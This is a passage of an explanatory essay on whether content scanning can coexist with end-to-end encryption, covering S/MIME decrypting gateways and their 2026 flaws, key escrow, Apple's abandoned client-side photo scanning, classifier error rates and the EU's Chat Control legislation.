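Now suppose the rule is "mentions the strike". Those 20 verdicts, combined with the names and dates in the headers, give the employer a list of who has been discussing a strike, with whom and when. The other 980 verdicts help the employer guess whom to ignore. An employer who wants to find and dismiss the organisers does not need the text. Limiting the number of bits therefore offers little protection unless the rule is limited too.

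Matching against known files can reveal even more with a single bit. Suppose the employer gives the scanner the fingerprint of one leaked memo. If an attachment matches, the employer knows its entire contents, however large it is, because the employer already has the memo.

The bound of one bit per message also assumes that the inspector asks only one question about each message. If the price in Anna's contract is a whole number of euros below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), a competitor who can put yes-or-no questions to the scanner can find the exact price with twenty of them. The competitor asks whether the price is at least 524,288, then repeats the question with the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range. Anyone who relies on a small output to protect privacy also has to control who writes the questions and how often they can change them.

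### Five scanners

The simplest case is a virus scanner on Ben's computer that tells only Ben what it finds. This fits any sensible definition of end-to-end encryption, because Anna meant the contract to be readable on Ben's computer and no outsider learns the result. In *Guidelines on Electronic Mail Security*, NIST offered this kind of scanning as the fallback for organisations whose mail scanners cannot decrypt messages.

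Knodel and colleagues nevertheless list anti-virus plug-ins, spam filters and fraud protection among the tools that conflict with the security and privacy of an end-to-end application. They do not explain why, but the most likely reason is that a plug-in is another company's code with access to the plaintext, and an update could change where it sends its results. That is a real risk, but it applies to much of the software on Ben's computer, including his mail program. The practical drawback for the hospital is that every computer needs a working scanner.

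Suppose the same scanner now reports its matches to an outside authority. It reads the same text and reaches the same verdicts, nobody new holds a key, and Anna's contract is still ciphertext at every hop. But someone whom neither Anna nor Ben chose now learns about the content, so the secrecy that the original argument assumes is lost. This arrangement counts as end-to-end encrypted only under the definition that considers keys alone. The original argument is therefore wrong to object to the inspection itself, which was harmless until the scanner began to report its matches.

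A spam filter that Ben has chosen himself is harder to classify. If it runs on his computer and keeps its results there, it is no different from the silent virus scanner. But many filters are outside services. Moriarty and Morton describe providers that examine the headers and content of an organisation's incoming mail before passing it on. Such a provider cannot read S/MIME messages in transit, so Ben's program would have to decrypt each one and send the provider the text.

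In that case the encryption between Anna and Ben has worked, and Ben has then shown her message to someone else. Anna always ran that risk, because encryption has never stopped a recipient from forwarding mail. But sending a company every message automatically is different from forwarding an occasional email. The company reads everything Anna sends Ben, without her knowledge, and if many of her other contacts use the same service, it may read most of what she writes. It seems fair to call the message end-to-end encrypted as far as Ben, provided nobody suggests to Anna that only Ben will read it.

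With the employer's gateway, the answer depends on whether Anna is writing to Ben or to the hospital. The contract is between her company and the hospital, and Ben handles it as part of his job. If the recipient is the hospital, the gateway is one of the recipient's own machines, and the contract is end-to-end encrypted from Anna to the hospital. Employers tend to see it this way. Moriarty and Morton explain that large enterprises own the platforms, network and data, and are responsible for their security. NIST also accepts that an enterprise security administrator may need access to staff members' private keys.

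If Anna instead writes to Ben in confidence about misconduct by the hospital's managers, the same gateway with the same key is an eavesdropper. No cipher can distinguish the two emails. Anna can't tell from her mail program whether the hospital can read her email, because the program encrypts to Ben's certificate whether or not the hospital has a copy of his private key. Gillmor and colleagues argue that protections have to be visible and comprehensible to both sender and recipient, and that they do not really reach the "end" if one of the two is unaware of them. An honest label on Anna's screen would name the ends, for example "encrypted to the hospital", because "end-to-end encrypted" leaves them unspecified.

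The last case is a sealed classifier, a device that nobody can open, which takes in a message and outputs one bit. Engineers have tried to approximate it with special hardware and with computation on encrypted data. If the seal were perfect, nobody could learn anything except the bit, so the privacy of the message would depend on who receives the bit and what it indicates about the message.

If the bit goes to Ben alone, no outsider learns anything. Knodel and colleagues would still object to a device that decrypts the message along the way to evaluate it, because they treat any decryption between sender and recipient as a breach. That objection would not apply to a device that worked only on the ciphertext. If the bit goes to the mail provider, the provider learns the answer to the question, which might be the one about the strike. Even perfect encryption does not prevent this, and it may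 make it harder for users to find out what the rule is.

The provider may learn the scan result even if the device never sends it. If the device blocks every flagged message, the provider can see which messages go in and don't come out, because it carries the mail on both sides of the device. An automatic notice telling Anna that Ben's system rejected her email would reveal the result to her and to anyone who can read the notice in transit.

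### The premise that each proposal rejects

A narrower version of the original claim holds in all these cases: no outsider can receive a useful verdict on a message whose content must stay secret from outsiders. Proposals for combining scanning with end-to-end encryption avoid this conflict in different ways, but each requires users to take something on trust.

| Proposal | Premise it rejects | What users have to trust or accept |
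|---|---|---|
| Give the scanner a key | The inspector is an outsider | That the sender and recipients freely chose the scanner as a reader |
| Scan on the recipient's device and tell only the recipient | The inspector is an outsider | That the scanner keeps its results on the device |
| Scan on the device and report matches to someone else | Outsiders learn nothing | That keeping the keys private is protection enough |
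| Use a sealed classifier and send the bit to the provider | Outsiders learn nothing | That the rule is narrow and nobody will widen it |
| Use a sealed classifier and send the bit only to the recipient | Whoever judges the content learns about it | That the seal holds and the verdict does not leak through blocked mail |

The two proposals that show verdicts only to the recipient preserve the most secrecy, but they may not give the hospital everything it wants. Although a silent scanner can stop Ben from opening an infected contract, it can't warn the IT department that forty of his colleagues received the same file that morning, because someone other than the recipients would have to see the verdicts.

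## Giving the scanner the keys

If a hospital wants to detect when forty of its staff receive the same infected file, the simplest solution is to give one of its own machines a decryption key. Organisations that use S/MIME do this in two ways. Some run a gateway that decrypts each message, scans it and delivers the plaintext. Others run a scanner that holds copies of the staff's private keys, inspects the decrypted text and passes on the original ciphertext. Both methods make malware scanning possible again, but they also give another machine access to the decrypted mail.

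### Who can read the mail afterwards

A gateway that delivers plaintext holds the private keys of everyone it serves. Anna encrypts the contract to Ben's certificate. The gateway uses Ben's private key to recover the session key, decrypts the contract, scans it and passes the plaintext to the mailbox server. Ben's mail program needs no S/MIME support, and he may never learn that Anna encrypted the contract. Poddebniak and colleagues explain that large enterprises use such gateways so that employees don't have to install extensions or generate keys.

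The administrators of the gateway and the mailbox server can now read the contract, as can Ben and Chloe. Someone who breaks into the mailbox server gets the stored mail in plaintext, which S/MIME would otherwise have prevented. Someone who breaks into the gateway can read all the mail passing through it and, if they copy the private keys, can also decrypt any older mail they have collected elsewhere. But the encryption still protects the contract on its way to the hospital, so Anna's mail server and any relays can't read it.

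A mail provider can do the same job for its customers. Google introduced such a service, hosted S/MIME, in early 2017. The customer uploads each user's certificate and private key, and the provider encrypts and decrypts the mail on its own servers. *SoK* (2018), a survey of research on securing email, notes that the provider can then filter spam and malware. It rates the service's confidentiality as more reliable than opportunistic TLS's, but does not count the service as end-to-end encryption.

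A scanner that passes on the ciphertext exposes less. It decrypts a temporary copy of the contract, checks it, deletes it and forwards the message exactly as Anna sent it. The mailbox server stores only ciphertext, so a thief there learns little beyond the headers. Ben's own program decrypts the message, checks Anna's signature and can see which parts she encrypted. But the scanner's administrators can still read everything, and a break-in at the scanner is as serious as one at a decrypting gateway. The scanner also can't remove an infected attachment without rebuilding the message and invalidating the signature, so it has to deliver the whole email or hold it back.

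Anna normally learns nothing about either arrangement, because her program receives only Ben's certificate. Some organisations are more open and use one certificate in their own name instead of one for each employee.

### Copying one kind of key and not the other

Key escrow means storing a copy of a decryption key with a third party. Besides allowing scanning, it helps an organisation keep access to its own mail. If Ben loses his only key or leaves without handing it over, the hospital can no longer read years of encrypted mail about its own contracts.

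This reasoning does not apply to Ben's signing key. If he loses it, he can get a new one, and anyone can still check his old signatures with the old public key. A scanner doesn't need it either, since checking a signature takes only the public key. But anyone with a copy could sign documents as Ben, and Ben could then plausibly deny having signed anything.

The usual advice is to give each employee two key pairs, one for encryption and one for signatures, and to escrow only the private decryption key. Someone who steals the escrowed keys can then read employees' mail but can't sign in their names. Services that sign outgoing mail automatically, as hosted S/MIME does, lose this protection because they also need the signing key. A signature from such a service shows that the message came through the sender's account, but it is weaker evidence that the sender approved it.

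### The case for adding a reader

The hospital has a good claim to read what Anna sends, because it is a party to the contract and owns the mailbox. It may also have legal duties that it can't meet without access. US securities firms, for instance, must keep and supervise their staff's business correspondence. A firm that couldn't read the mail would have to forbid encryption or break the rules.

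Without a decrypting gateway, there may be no S/MIME at all. Many employees would never set up certificates themselves, and without certificates the contract would be protected only by TLS between servers. For those employees, a gateway is an improvement over that.

Malware makes a further case, because an infected laptop can leak mail too. Suppose that the hospital has N employees. In a given year, each employee's computer has a probability p of an infection that exposes that person's mail, and the gateway has a probability q of a break-in that exposes everyone's. If these events are independent, the expected number of exposed mailboxes is:

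E = N(p + q − pq)

In an invented example, a hospital has 2,000 employees, and each employee's mailbox has a 1% chance per year (p) of being exposed through an endpoint. Without a decrypting gateway, the hospital should expect 20 exposed mailboxes a year. If scanning at the gateway cuts p to 0.4%, and the yearly chance of a gateway breach that exposes every mailbox (q) is 0.2%, the expected number falls to about 12. If q is 1%, it rises to about 28. Scanning reduces the expected number only if it prevents more risk at the endpoints than the gateway adds.

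The gateway also changes the kind of loss, and the average doesn't show this. In the favourable case, about four of the 12 exposed mailboxes come from a one-in-500 chance each year that all 2,000 leak together. A hospital can handle a dozen separate incidents much more easily than the loss of everyone's mail, so it may reasonably refuse a gateway that lowers the average number of exposed mailboxes.

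### Mail programs that leak only behind a gateway

A gateway can also make the mail programs behind it less secure. Poddebniak and colleagues expected 17 mail programs to leak behind a simple decrypting gateway, but only five of these allowed direct exfiltration when they did the decrypting themselves. The other 12 were apparently open to this attack only when a gateway decrypted for them.

A gateway that decrypts email discards information the mail program needs. A careful mail program keeps decrypted text separate from a stranger's text in the same email. Behind a gateway, all the text arrives unencrypted, so the program can't tell which part had been encrypted. Thunderbird's rule of decrypting only fully encrypted messages doesn't help if the gateway does the decrypting. Schwenk and colleagues designed their decryption context for mail programs, so a gateway would have to check it before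 decrypting the message.

Gateways are expensive and hard to obtain, so Poddebniak and colleagues could test only two. One was configured insecurely, and they found a way to leak messages through it. The other showed only the first part of each email and turned the rest into attachments, which kept the secret text separate. They found no direct exploit against it in the time they had. Two products are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the second shows that a gateway can prevent this leak.

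### Five flaws in CipherMail

Martijn Brinkers, writing on the website of the gateway maker CipherMail soon after EFAIL, judged the company's gateway safe from direct exfiltration because it placed decrypted text in a separate part of the email. The gateway also would not decrypt OpenPGP messages without a correct MDC, the checksum that detects tampering. He conceded that altered S/MIME messages might still leak if the recipient's program loaded remote content.

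In 2026, the Applied Cryptography Research Group at ETH Zurich reported several ways to make the gateway leak mail or misstate how far a message could be trusted. CipherMail found related problems while investigating, bringing the total to five, and fixed them in version 6.3.3. None of the flaws gave an attacker a private key or control of the gateway. Most required the attacker to have already stolen an encrypted message.

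Three of the flaws could expose the text of a message. One was the S/MIME weakness that Brinkers had acknowledged. CipherMail had added a check for tampering in 2018 but left it off by default, so standard installations had no defence. The new version examines every decrypted S/MIME message for signs of alteration, such as random-looking bytes where readable text should be. If it finds any, it removes remote content and disables web links. The repair is sensible, but it relies on recognising the traces of an attack, because a CBC message has no integrity check to show whether it has been altered.

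The OpenPGP flaw undermined Brinkers' confidence in the MDC. This checksum covers only the encrypted data, and an attacker could place unencrypted text beside that data in the same OpenPGP message. The gateway accepted the checksum and then joined the decrypted text with the unencrypted text. It now delivers the original ciphertext instead.

The decrypted text could leak through a security product as well as through Ben's mail program. Many organisations use products that open or rewrite links to protect staff from malicious sites, and checking links is one reason to decrypt mail at the gateway. CipherMail names Microsoft's Safe Links and Proofpoint's URL Defense as examples of these products. If such a product opens the attacker's link to test it, the contract leaks even if Ben never reads the email.

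The remaining leak involved bounce messages, the notices that mail servers send when they can't deliver an email. A bounce goes to the sender's address and often quotes the failed message. If an attacker sends a stolen encrypted message and delivery fails after the gateway has decrypted it, the attacker may receive the plaintext in the bounce.

Even a bounce without the text can reveal whether decryption succeeded. With enough bounces, an attacker can work out a CBC message one byte at a time. CipherMail estimates an average of 128 bounces per byte, or about 134 million for a one-megabyte message. At 50 a second, that would take about a month and be very noticeable. A short secret is in much more danger, because CipherMail estimates that 64 bytes, enough for a password, would take about 8,000 bounces. At ten a second, that is less than a quarter of an hour.

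Attacks that need thousands of responses are unrealistic against a person because, as Poddebniak and colleagues observed in 2018, users are unlikely to open that many strange emails without becoming suspicious. A gateway, however, decrypts every email automatically.

CipherMail's main fix replaces the sender's address on encrypted mail with an address inside the organisation, so that bounces never reach the attacker. The company calls this the most important configuration step, but the setting is off by default. The gateway's own bounces no longer include the message body, but other mail servers behind it can still return the decrypted text. An administrator who installs the update and changes nothing else therefore remains exposed. CipherMail warns that the same problem affects encryption gateways in general unless they control where bounces go.

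The last two flaws could make unsigned content appear signed. When a gateway checks signatures for Ben, it has to show him the result, which CipherMail can do by adding a tag such as "[signed]" to the subject line. Attackers could disguise fake tags so that the gateway failed to remove them. Someone whose key the gateway already trusted could also send a partly unsigned email, and the gateway would mark it as validly signed without the usual warning about mixed content. CipherMail corrected both checks and advised customers not to base automated decisions on subject tags.

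### SEPPmail and the cost of a break-in

Three members of the ETH group, Andris Suter-Dörig, Matteo Scarlata and Kenny Paterson, also found flaws in SEPPmail, a gateway widely used in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. One closely resembled the mistake behind direct exfiltration. SEPPmail decrypted OpenPGP text without isolating it from the surrounding unencrypted text, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-2747* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

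Another flaw put outgoing mail at risk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-29140* (2026) describes how an attacker could attach extra certificates to a signature and cause the gateway to use them for future mail to a victim. If the victim were Anna, the hospital could send her a reply encrypted with the attacker's key, which the attacker could intercept and read. The hospital's staff would be unlikely to notice, because the gateway chooses the certificates for them.

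Some of the problems arose because a gateway is one more program that has to interpret each message. SEPPmail and other mail systems could read the same address differently, which let an attacker fake an email's source or decrypt the email, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27444* (2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-29143* (2026) reports that content inside an encrypted message could control headers that the system trusted. *CVE-2026-2748 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how attackers could forge signatures by exploiting spaces in the email addresses on certificates. SEPPmail fixed these flaws in versions 15.0.1 and 15.0.3.

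The ETH findings led InfoGuard Labs, a Swiss security team, to examine parts of SEPPmail that the university project had not covered. Its *SeppMail Secure E-Mail Gateway* (2026) reports a flaw in the large-file transfer feature that allowed a complete takeover. An intruder could read all mail traffic and stay on the gateway indefinitely. The Hacker News (2026) gave the flaw's severity score as 10.0, the maximum. Only customers with a licence for the feature were at risk, but InfoGuard Labs' scan suggested that most had one.

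A separate flaw in a newer, opt-in web interface exposed stored mail, password hashes and keys. If those keys included the ones that decrypt staff mail, a thief could still read any encrypted mail collected earlier, even after the organization replaced the gateway. SEPPmail had fixed both flaws by version 15.0.4.

InfoGuard Labs used AI agents alongside human testers and found promising leads in less than an hour. One agent did most of the work of finding and exploiting the file-transfer flaw. The team also noted that an organisation's defenders can rarely see what happens inside these appliances. Attackers have always had good reason to target a machine that holds everyone's keys, and they now need less time and skill to find a way in.

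These discoveries don't show that gateways are less secure than mail programs. EFAIL affected nearly every program that supported S/MIME, and a hospital can update one gateway much faster than 2,000 laptops. But a gateway flaw can expose everyone's mail at once, and installing a gateway doesn't fix the flaws in the mail programs behind it.

### "Keys Under Doormats" and its critics

The best-known general argument against third-party access is *Keys Under Doormats*, which fifteen cryptographers and security specialists, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, published in July 2015. American and British officials wanted what they called exceptional access, a guaranteed way for legally authorized investigators to read encrypted data. Abelson and colleagues objected that this would reverse recent progress in security, make systems more complex and create concentrated targets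 for attackers.

The progress they had in mind included forward secrecy, which requires programs to delete keys soon after use. A third party can't keep access to old messages unless someone retains a key. This objection barely applies to the hospital's gateway for now, because S/MIME lacks forward secrecy. It would matter if the standard's maintainers tried to add forward secrecy, since organisations that depend on escrowed keys would have a reason to resist.

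The objection about complexity fits the 2026 findings well. Bounce messages and decrypting mail before scanning it are each useful, but together they could send plaintext to an attacker. Link checkers caused a similar problem. SEPPmail illustrates the danger of a concentrated target, although only within one organisation. A national system would attract more capable attackers and expose far more people.

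Scale is also the main reason not to apply the whole argument to employers. Abelson and colleagues opposed a legal requirement that would cover many products and countries, and users who had never agreed to it. They asked which governments would have access and who would supervise them. Those questions don't arise when a hospital installs a gateway for its own business mail. The hospital chooses the product, bears much of the loss if it fails, and can switch it off.

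Supporters of government access have used company systems as evidence for their side. In an October 2017 speech, Rod Rosenstein, then US deputy attorney general, argued that "responsible encryption" already existed. His examples included central key management and the scanning of email content. Such systems do work and customers want them, but that is weak evidence that they are secure enough to impose on everyone, and the gateway flaws of 2026 weaken it further.

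Others proposed designs meant to make access rare. In 2018, the computer scientist Stefan Savage outlined a design for locked phones in which investigators would need the device in their hands, the manufacturer's help with that particular phone, and a waiting period, so nobody could use it to search millions of phones secretly. The same year, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging provider could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat without storing everyone's keys or weakening the cipher. In a 2019 open letter, 47 companies, organisations and experts replied that the app would have to mislead users about who was in the conversation.

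A malware scanner has to open every message within seconds, so its keys must always be available. That rules out safeguards that are practical only for rarely used keys, such as a waiting period or a separate approval for each email. The hospital can still reduce the risk of key theft by keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device that decrypts on request without releasing the key. An intruder could then read mail only while they had access to the gateway, but that could be a long time if nobody monitors the appliance closely.

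## Scanning on the user's device

Moving the scanner from the hospital's gateway to each person's own phone or laptop removes the need for a machine that holds everyone's keys. In client-side scanning, a program inspects content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, and reports matches to someone else. Most proposals concern messaging apps and online photo storage, and most aim to find images of child sexual abuse. If Anna's messaging app had such a scanner and she sent Ben a photo, it would work like this:

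1. A child protection organisation compiles a list of fingerprints of illegal images, or a company trains a classifier to recognise new ones.
2. The app's provider sends the list or the classifier to every user's phone.
3. When Anna presses "send", the app checks the photo while it is still plaintext.
4. If the photo matches, the app sends a report to the provider or an authority, perhaps with a copy of the photo.
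5. The app encrypts the photo for Ben and delivers it as usual.

A virus scanner on Ben's laptop also works from someone else's list, but it reports only to Ben, and he can remove it if he stops trusting it. With client-side scanning, someone else decides what to look for and receives the matches, and Ben may be the person they are looking for.

Apple announced features of both kinds on 5 August 2021. One would use a classifier on a child's phone to blur nude images the child received in Apple's Messages app. Apple originally planned to let parents choose to receive an alert if a child under 13 viewed or sent such an image. Critics pointed out that some children have abusive parents, and Apple dropped the alerts before releasing the feature that December. The other feature, which would report users to Apple, became the best-known attempt at client-side scanning.

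### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

The plan covered photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store. Apple could have checked them on its servers, as other companies already did, because it held the keys to iCloud Photos at the time. It moved part of the check to the phone so that it would learn about matches only in accounts with many of them.

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if someone resizes a photo. Apple's NeuralHash used a neural network to compute a 96-bit fingerprint from a picture's appearance, so a resized copy would normally have the same fingerprint as the original. The phone would compare these fingerprints with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. To keep any one government from controlling the list, Apple would include only entries that at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied.

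Apple encrypted the list so that users could not read it. For each photo, the phone produced a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet containing the photo's fingerprint and a small, low-quality copy of the picture. The phone could not determine whether the photo matched an entry on the list. Apple's server could remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matched.

The inner layer stayed locked until the account had about 30 matches. Apple used threshold secret sharing, a technique that splits a key into pieces. To split a key s so that any 30 pieces can recover it, the phone chooses random numbers a₁ to a₂₉ and defines a curve:

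f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Each voucher contains one point on the curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, 30 points determine this curve and let the server compute f(0), which is s. In the modular arithmetic that such schemes use, 29 points leave every possible value of s equally likely. The phone would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the real matches below the threshold.

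Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the small copies. If they confirmed the matches, they would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

Apple's target was a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging a given account. The threshold explains how it could aim so low. Let p be the chance that an innocent photo matches by accident, and N the number of photos in the account. If accidental matches are independent, the expected number is λ = Np, and for small λ the chance of at least 30 is roughly:

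P ≈ λ³⁰e^(−λ) / 30!

In Apple's tests, three of 100 million innocent photos falsely matched. To be safe, the company assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, so reporting single matches would have been reckless. But the chance of 30 false matches would reach one in a trillion only in a library of nearly six million photos.

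The weakest assumption in this calculation is that false matches are independent. If one of 40 nearly identical photos of the same scene falsely matches, all 40 may. The target also covers only accidental matches, not images that someone has designed to match.

### The objections and the withdrawal

Most critics accepted that the cryptography would do what Apple intended, but objected that the same system could search for anything. Two Princeton researchers, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, had built a similar system for encrypted messages and warned in the *Washington Post* that August that it was dangerous. Nothing in their design restricted it to abuse images, so a government could make a provider substitute a list of political material without users knowing.

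Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. It would also publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so users could check that they all had the same one. This would help protect against secretly targeting one person, but it would not show which images the list contains. And a company can refuse a government's demand only as long as refusing is legal.

About two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software. Within hours, others had produced two different-looking images with the same fingerprint. Apple said this was not the final version and that its servers would run a second, independent fingerprint check before any person saw an image. An attacker trying to frame someone would therefore have to plant about 30 images that matched in both checks and then fooled a human reviewer. That seems difficult, but Apple had estimated the risk of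 accidental matches, not deliberate ones.

More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, and on 3 September 2021 it postponed the launch. In December 2022 it abandoned the feature and began offering end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos as an option. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to a campaign group, repeating most of the critics' case. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to steal it, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

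### "Bugs in Our Pockets" and the reply from GCHQ

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021) generalised the objections. It was written by fourteen security researchers, several of whom, including Ross Anderson, had also written *Keys Under Doormats*. The 2021 paper accepted that client-side scanning does not tamper with the encryption keys, but argued that it defeats the purpose of encryption because the scanner reads the text before it is encrypted.

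They compared scanning on the device with a wiretap. Police normally tap the phone of someone they already suspect, often with a judge's approval, whereas a scanner in every phone searches everyone all the time. A phone also holds much more than its owner sends, such as notes, drafts and private photos. Apple limited its scan to photos bound for iCloud, but that was a policy decision, and a software update could have extended the scan to everything on the phone.

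The researchers also doubted that the scanner could stay trustworthy on devices that its targets control. Every offender would have a copy to study. An intruder who altered the list, or the program that reports matches, could spy on millions of people. Outsiders could not easily audit the list either, since possessing the images it is based on is a crime.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson answered critics of client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (July 2022). Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson was a senior cryptanalyst at its parent agency, GCHQ, but their paper was not government policy. They had earlier proposed silently adding investigators to encrypted chats. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of the situations society would face,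 though they agreed it needed more work.

Levy and Robinson proposed to address the problem of the list by spreading control over it. Child protection groups in several countries would have to agree on each entry, and cryptography would let outsiders verify that they had. Matches would go to a child protection charity before they reached the police. Levy and Robinson also considered different kinds of online abuse separately. To counter grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, they suggested a language model on the child's phone that would warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. The model would not report anyone itself, so this proposal is much closer to the virus scanner.

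These safeguards would make it hard for one dishonest official or charity to corrupt the list, but they offer less protection against a legislature that orders a provider to use an additional list. Defenders of scanning can fairly reply that such a legislature could already order Apple to send out spyware in an ordinary update. But it matters whether the tool already exists. When the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone, Apple objected that the court was ordering it to write new software. A company that already runs a scanner can't raise that objection to adding an entry to a list.

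Anderson replied to Levy and Robinson in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He questioned whether software could recognise grooming reliably, and argued that children at risk need local police, social workers and teachers more than they need artificial intelligence. This is a strong argument against relying on scanning alone, but a weaker one against matching known images, which can lead police to an offender whom no teacher or social worker knows about.

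The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, defends scanning for known images in particular. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the news site anoni.net, the IWF wrote in November 2025 that the matching technology is effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The first two claims are fairly easy to accept for services without end-to-end encryption. Whether the technology preserves privacy depends on who receives the result, as with the employer searching for a leaked memo.

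A milder design would block a matching image without sending a report off the phone. Anna and Ben's conversation would stay confidential, though someone else would still decide what Anna could send. This design would also do less to protect children, because police would receive no lead to the sender.

### One harmful message in a million

The dispute over principle would matter less if scanners made almost no mistakes. Whether they do depends heavily on what they look for. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that people send a billion messages and one in a million is harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

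- Harmful messages: 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000
- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Wrong flags: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. The gateway scanner in the earlier malware example had the same false positive rate, but about half its flags were correct because harmful messages were a thousand times more common there.

Human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes, but at 30 seconds per flag they would need more than 8,000 hours, and they would spend nearly all of it looking at innocent people's private messages. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

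Known-item matching does much better. Suppose each of the billion messages contains one photo, and 500 of the 1,000 harmful ones are copies of images on the list. If the matcher recognises all 500 and has the accidental error rate that Apple measured, it raises about 30 false alarms, so 94% of its alarms are correct. With Apple's more cautious assumption of a one-in-a-million error rate, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and a third of its alarms are correct. Requiring several matches per account removes nearly all of the false alarms caused by accidental matches.

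A threshold helps much less with a classifier, because a classifier tends to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly. A parent with many bath-time photos might trigger it again and again for the same innocent reason.

But the matcher misses the other 500 harmful messages in the example. It can't detect newly made images or grooming, which happens mostly in text. New images are often more urgent than known ones because the abuse may still be going on. This is why some police forces and governments want classifiers despite their errors.

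### What the measured error rates show

A classifier's published accuracy can be misleading if the test data contain a far higher share of abuse than ordinary messages do. In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission cited an image classifier from the US charity Thorn. At one setting, it found 80% of the abuse images in the test data, and 99.9% of its flags were correct. Assuming half of the test images showed abuse, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.08%. If only one image in a million showed abuse, about one in a thousand of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Any test set with plenty of abuse images would similarly overstate how often flags are correct in ordinary use.

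Results from real services are far better than this, though still poor. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them, about 52%, relevant under criminal law. The other 48% gave the police no case, even though providers had already decided they were worth reporting. That share isn't a classifier's false positive rate, because the reports came from several companies and methods, some after human review, and German law may permit an image that a provider's rules forbid. The figures also don't measure how much abuse the companies missed.

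An error can also keep doing harm after it has been discovered. Kashmir Hill described a case in the *New York Times* in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of email and photos.

The EU's latest scanning rules should produce better evidence. They require providers to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the rules took effect. But these figures will come only from services that can read their users' messages, because the rules exclude encrypted messages.

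### How EU law moved away from encrypted messages

The European Commission proposed a permanent law against child sexual abuse online in May 2022. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) notes that the original draft covered end-to-end encrypted content, which providers would have searched by client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected that part in 2023.

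The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took longer to agree. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, Denmark tried in 2025 to revive mandatory orders that would cover encrypted services, but gave up in the autumn after strong opposition from other governments. In November, the governments settled on a compromise without mandatory scanning. Euronews (2025) reported that the compromise also dropped the scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, but left platforms such as Instagram free to scan other messages themselves.

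That freedom depends on a separate, temporary law. Since December 2020, EU privacy rules for electronic communications have applied to webmail and messaging apps, so providers need an exemption to search private messages for abuse. The EU created one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that Parliament rejected a further extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. Europol's director expressed grave concern that day about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

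Some large companies went on scanning after the exemption lapsed. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) considered this illegal from April at the latest. The gap lasted until the summer, when the Council, unusually, sent Parliament a new text after Parliament had rejected the old one. On 9 July, Parliament added an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted communications, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains. The Council approved the changes on 23 July. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is valid until 3 April 2028.

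In the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the exemption does not cover communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". It therefore does not cover client-side scanning, whether an app scans Anna's photo before encrypting it (encryption "will be" applied) or scans it on Ben's phone after decryption (encryption "has been" applied). An exclusion that mentioned only encrypted data might have left both kinds of scanning within the exemption.

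For messages without end-to-end encryption, the regulation requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the provider reports it, but doesn't require this for known images. This fits the difference in error rates. Software that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to abuse. That condition made sense for simple keyword filters, but it is hard to see how a language model could meet it when judging whether a conversation is grooming, since the model works by processing what the conversation is about.

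### The unfinished permanent law

The permanent law is less clear. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission have provisionally agreed on a paragraph about encryption, which the Council of the EU (2026) quoted in a May note. Under that paragraph, the law may not weaken or circumvent encryption and creates no duty to decrypt data or provide access to end-to-end encrypted data. According to the note, this keeps encrypted content out of the law entirely, ruling out both voluntary searches and detection orders, in which an authority requires a provider to search.

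A month later, the Council's presidency described the agreement differently. In a note of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), it wrote that encrypted communications were "included in the scope", but clarified that providers had no duty to decrypt them. Under both readings, an authority could not order a provider to break its encryption, but the readings differ on whether a provider could choose to scan its users' phones. The paragraph forbids the law to circumvent encryption but does not directly forbid a company to do so. Meister thought client-side scanning was probably ruled out, and the wording doesn't seem to support a firmer conclusion.

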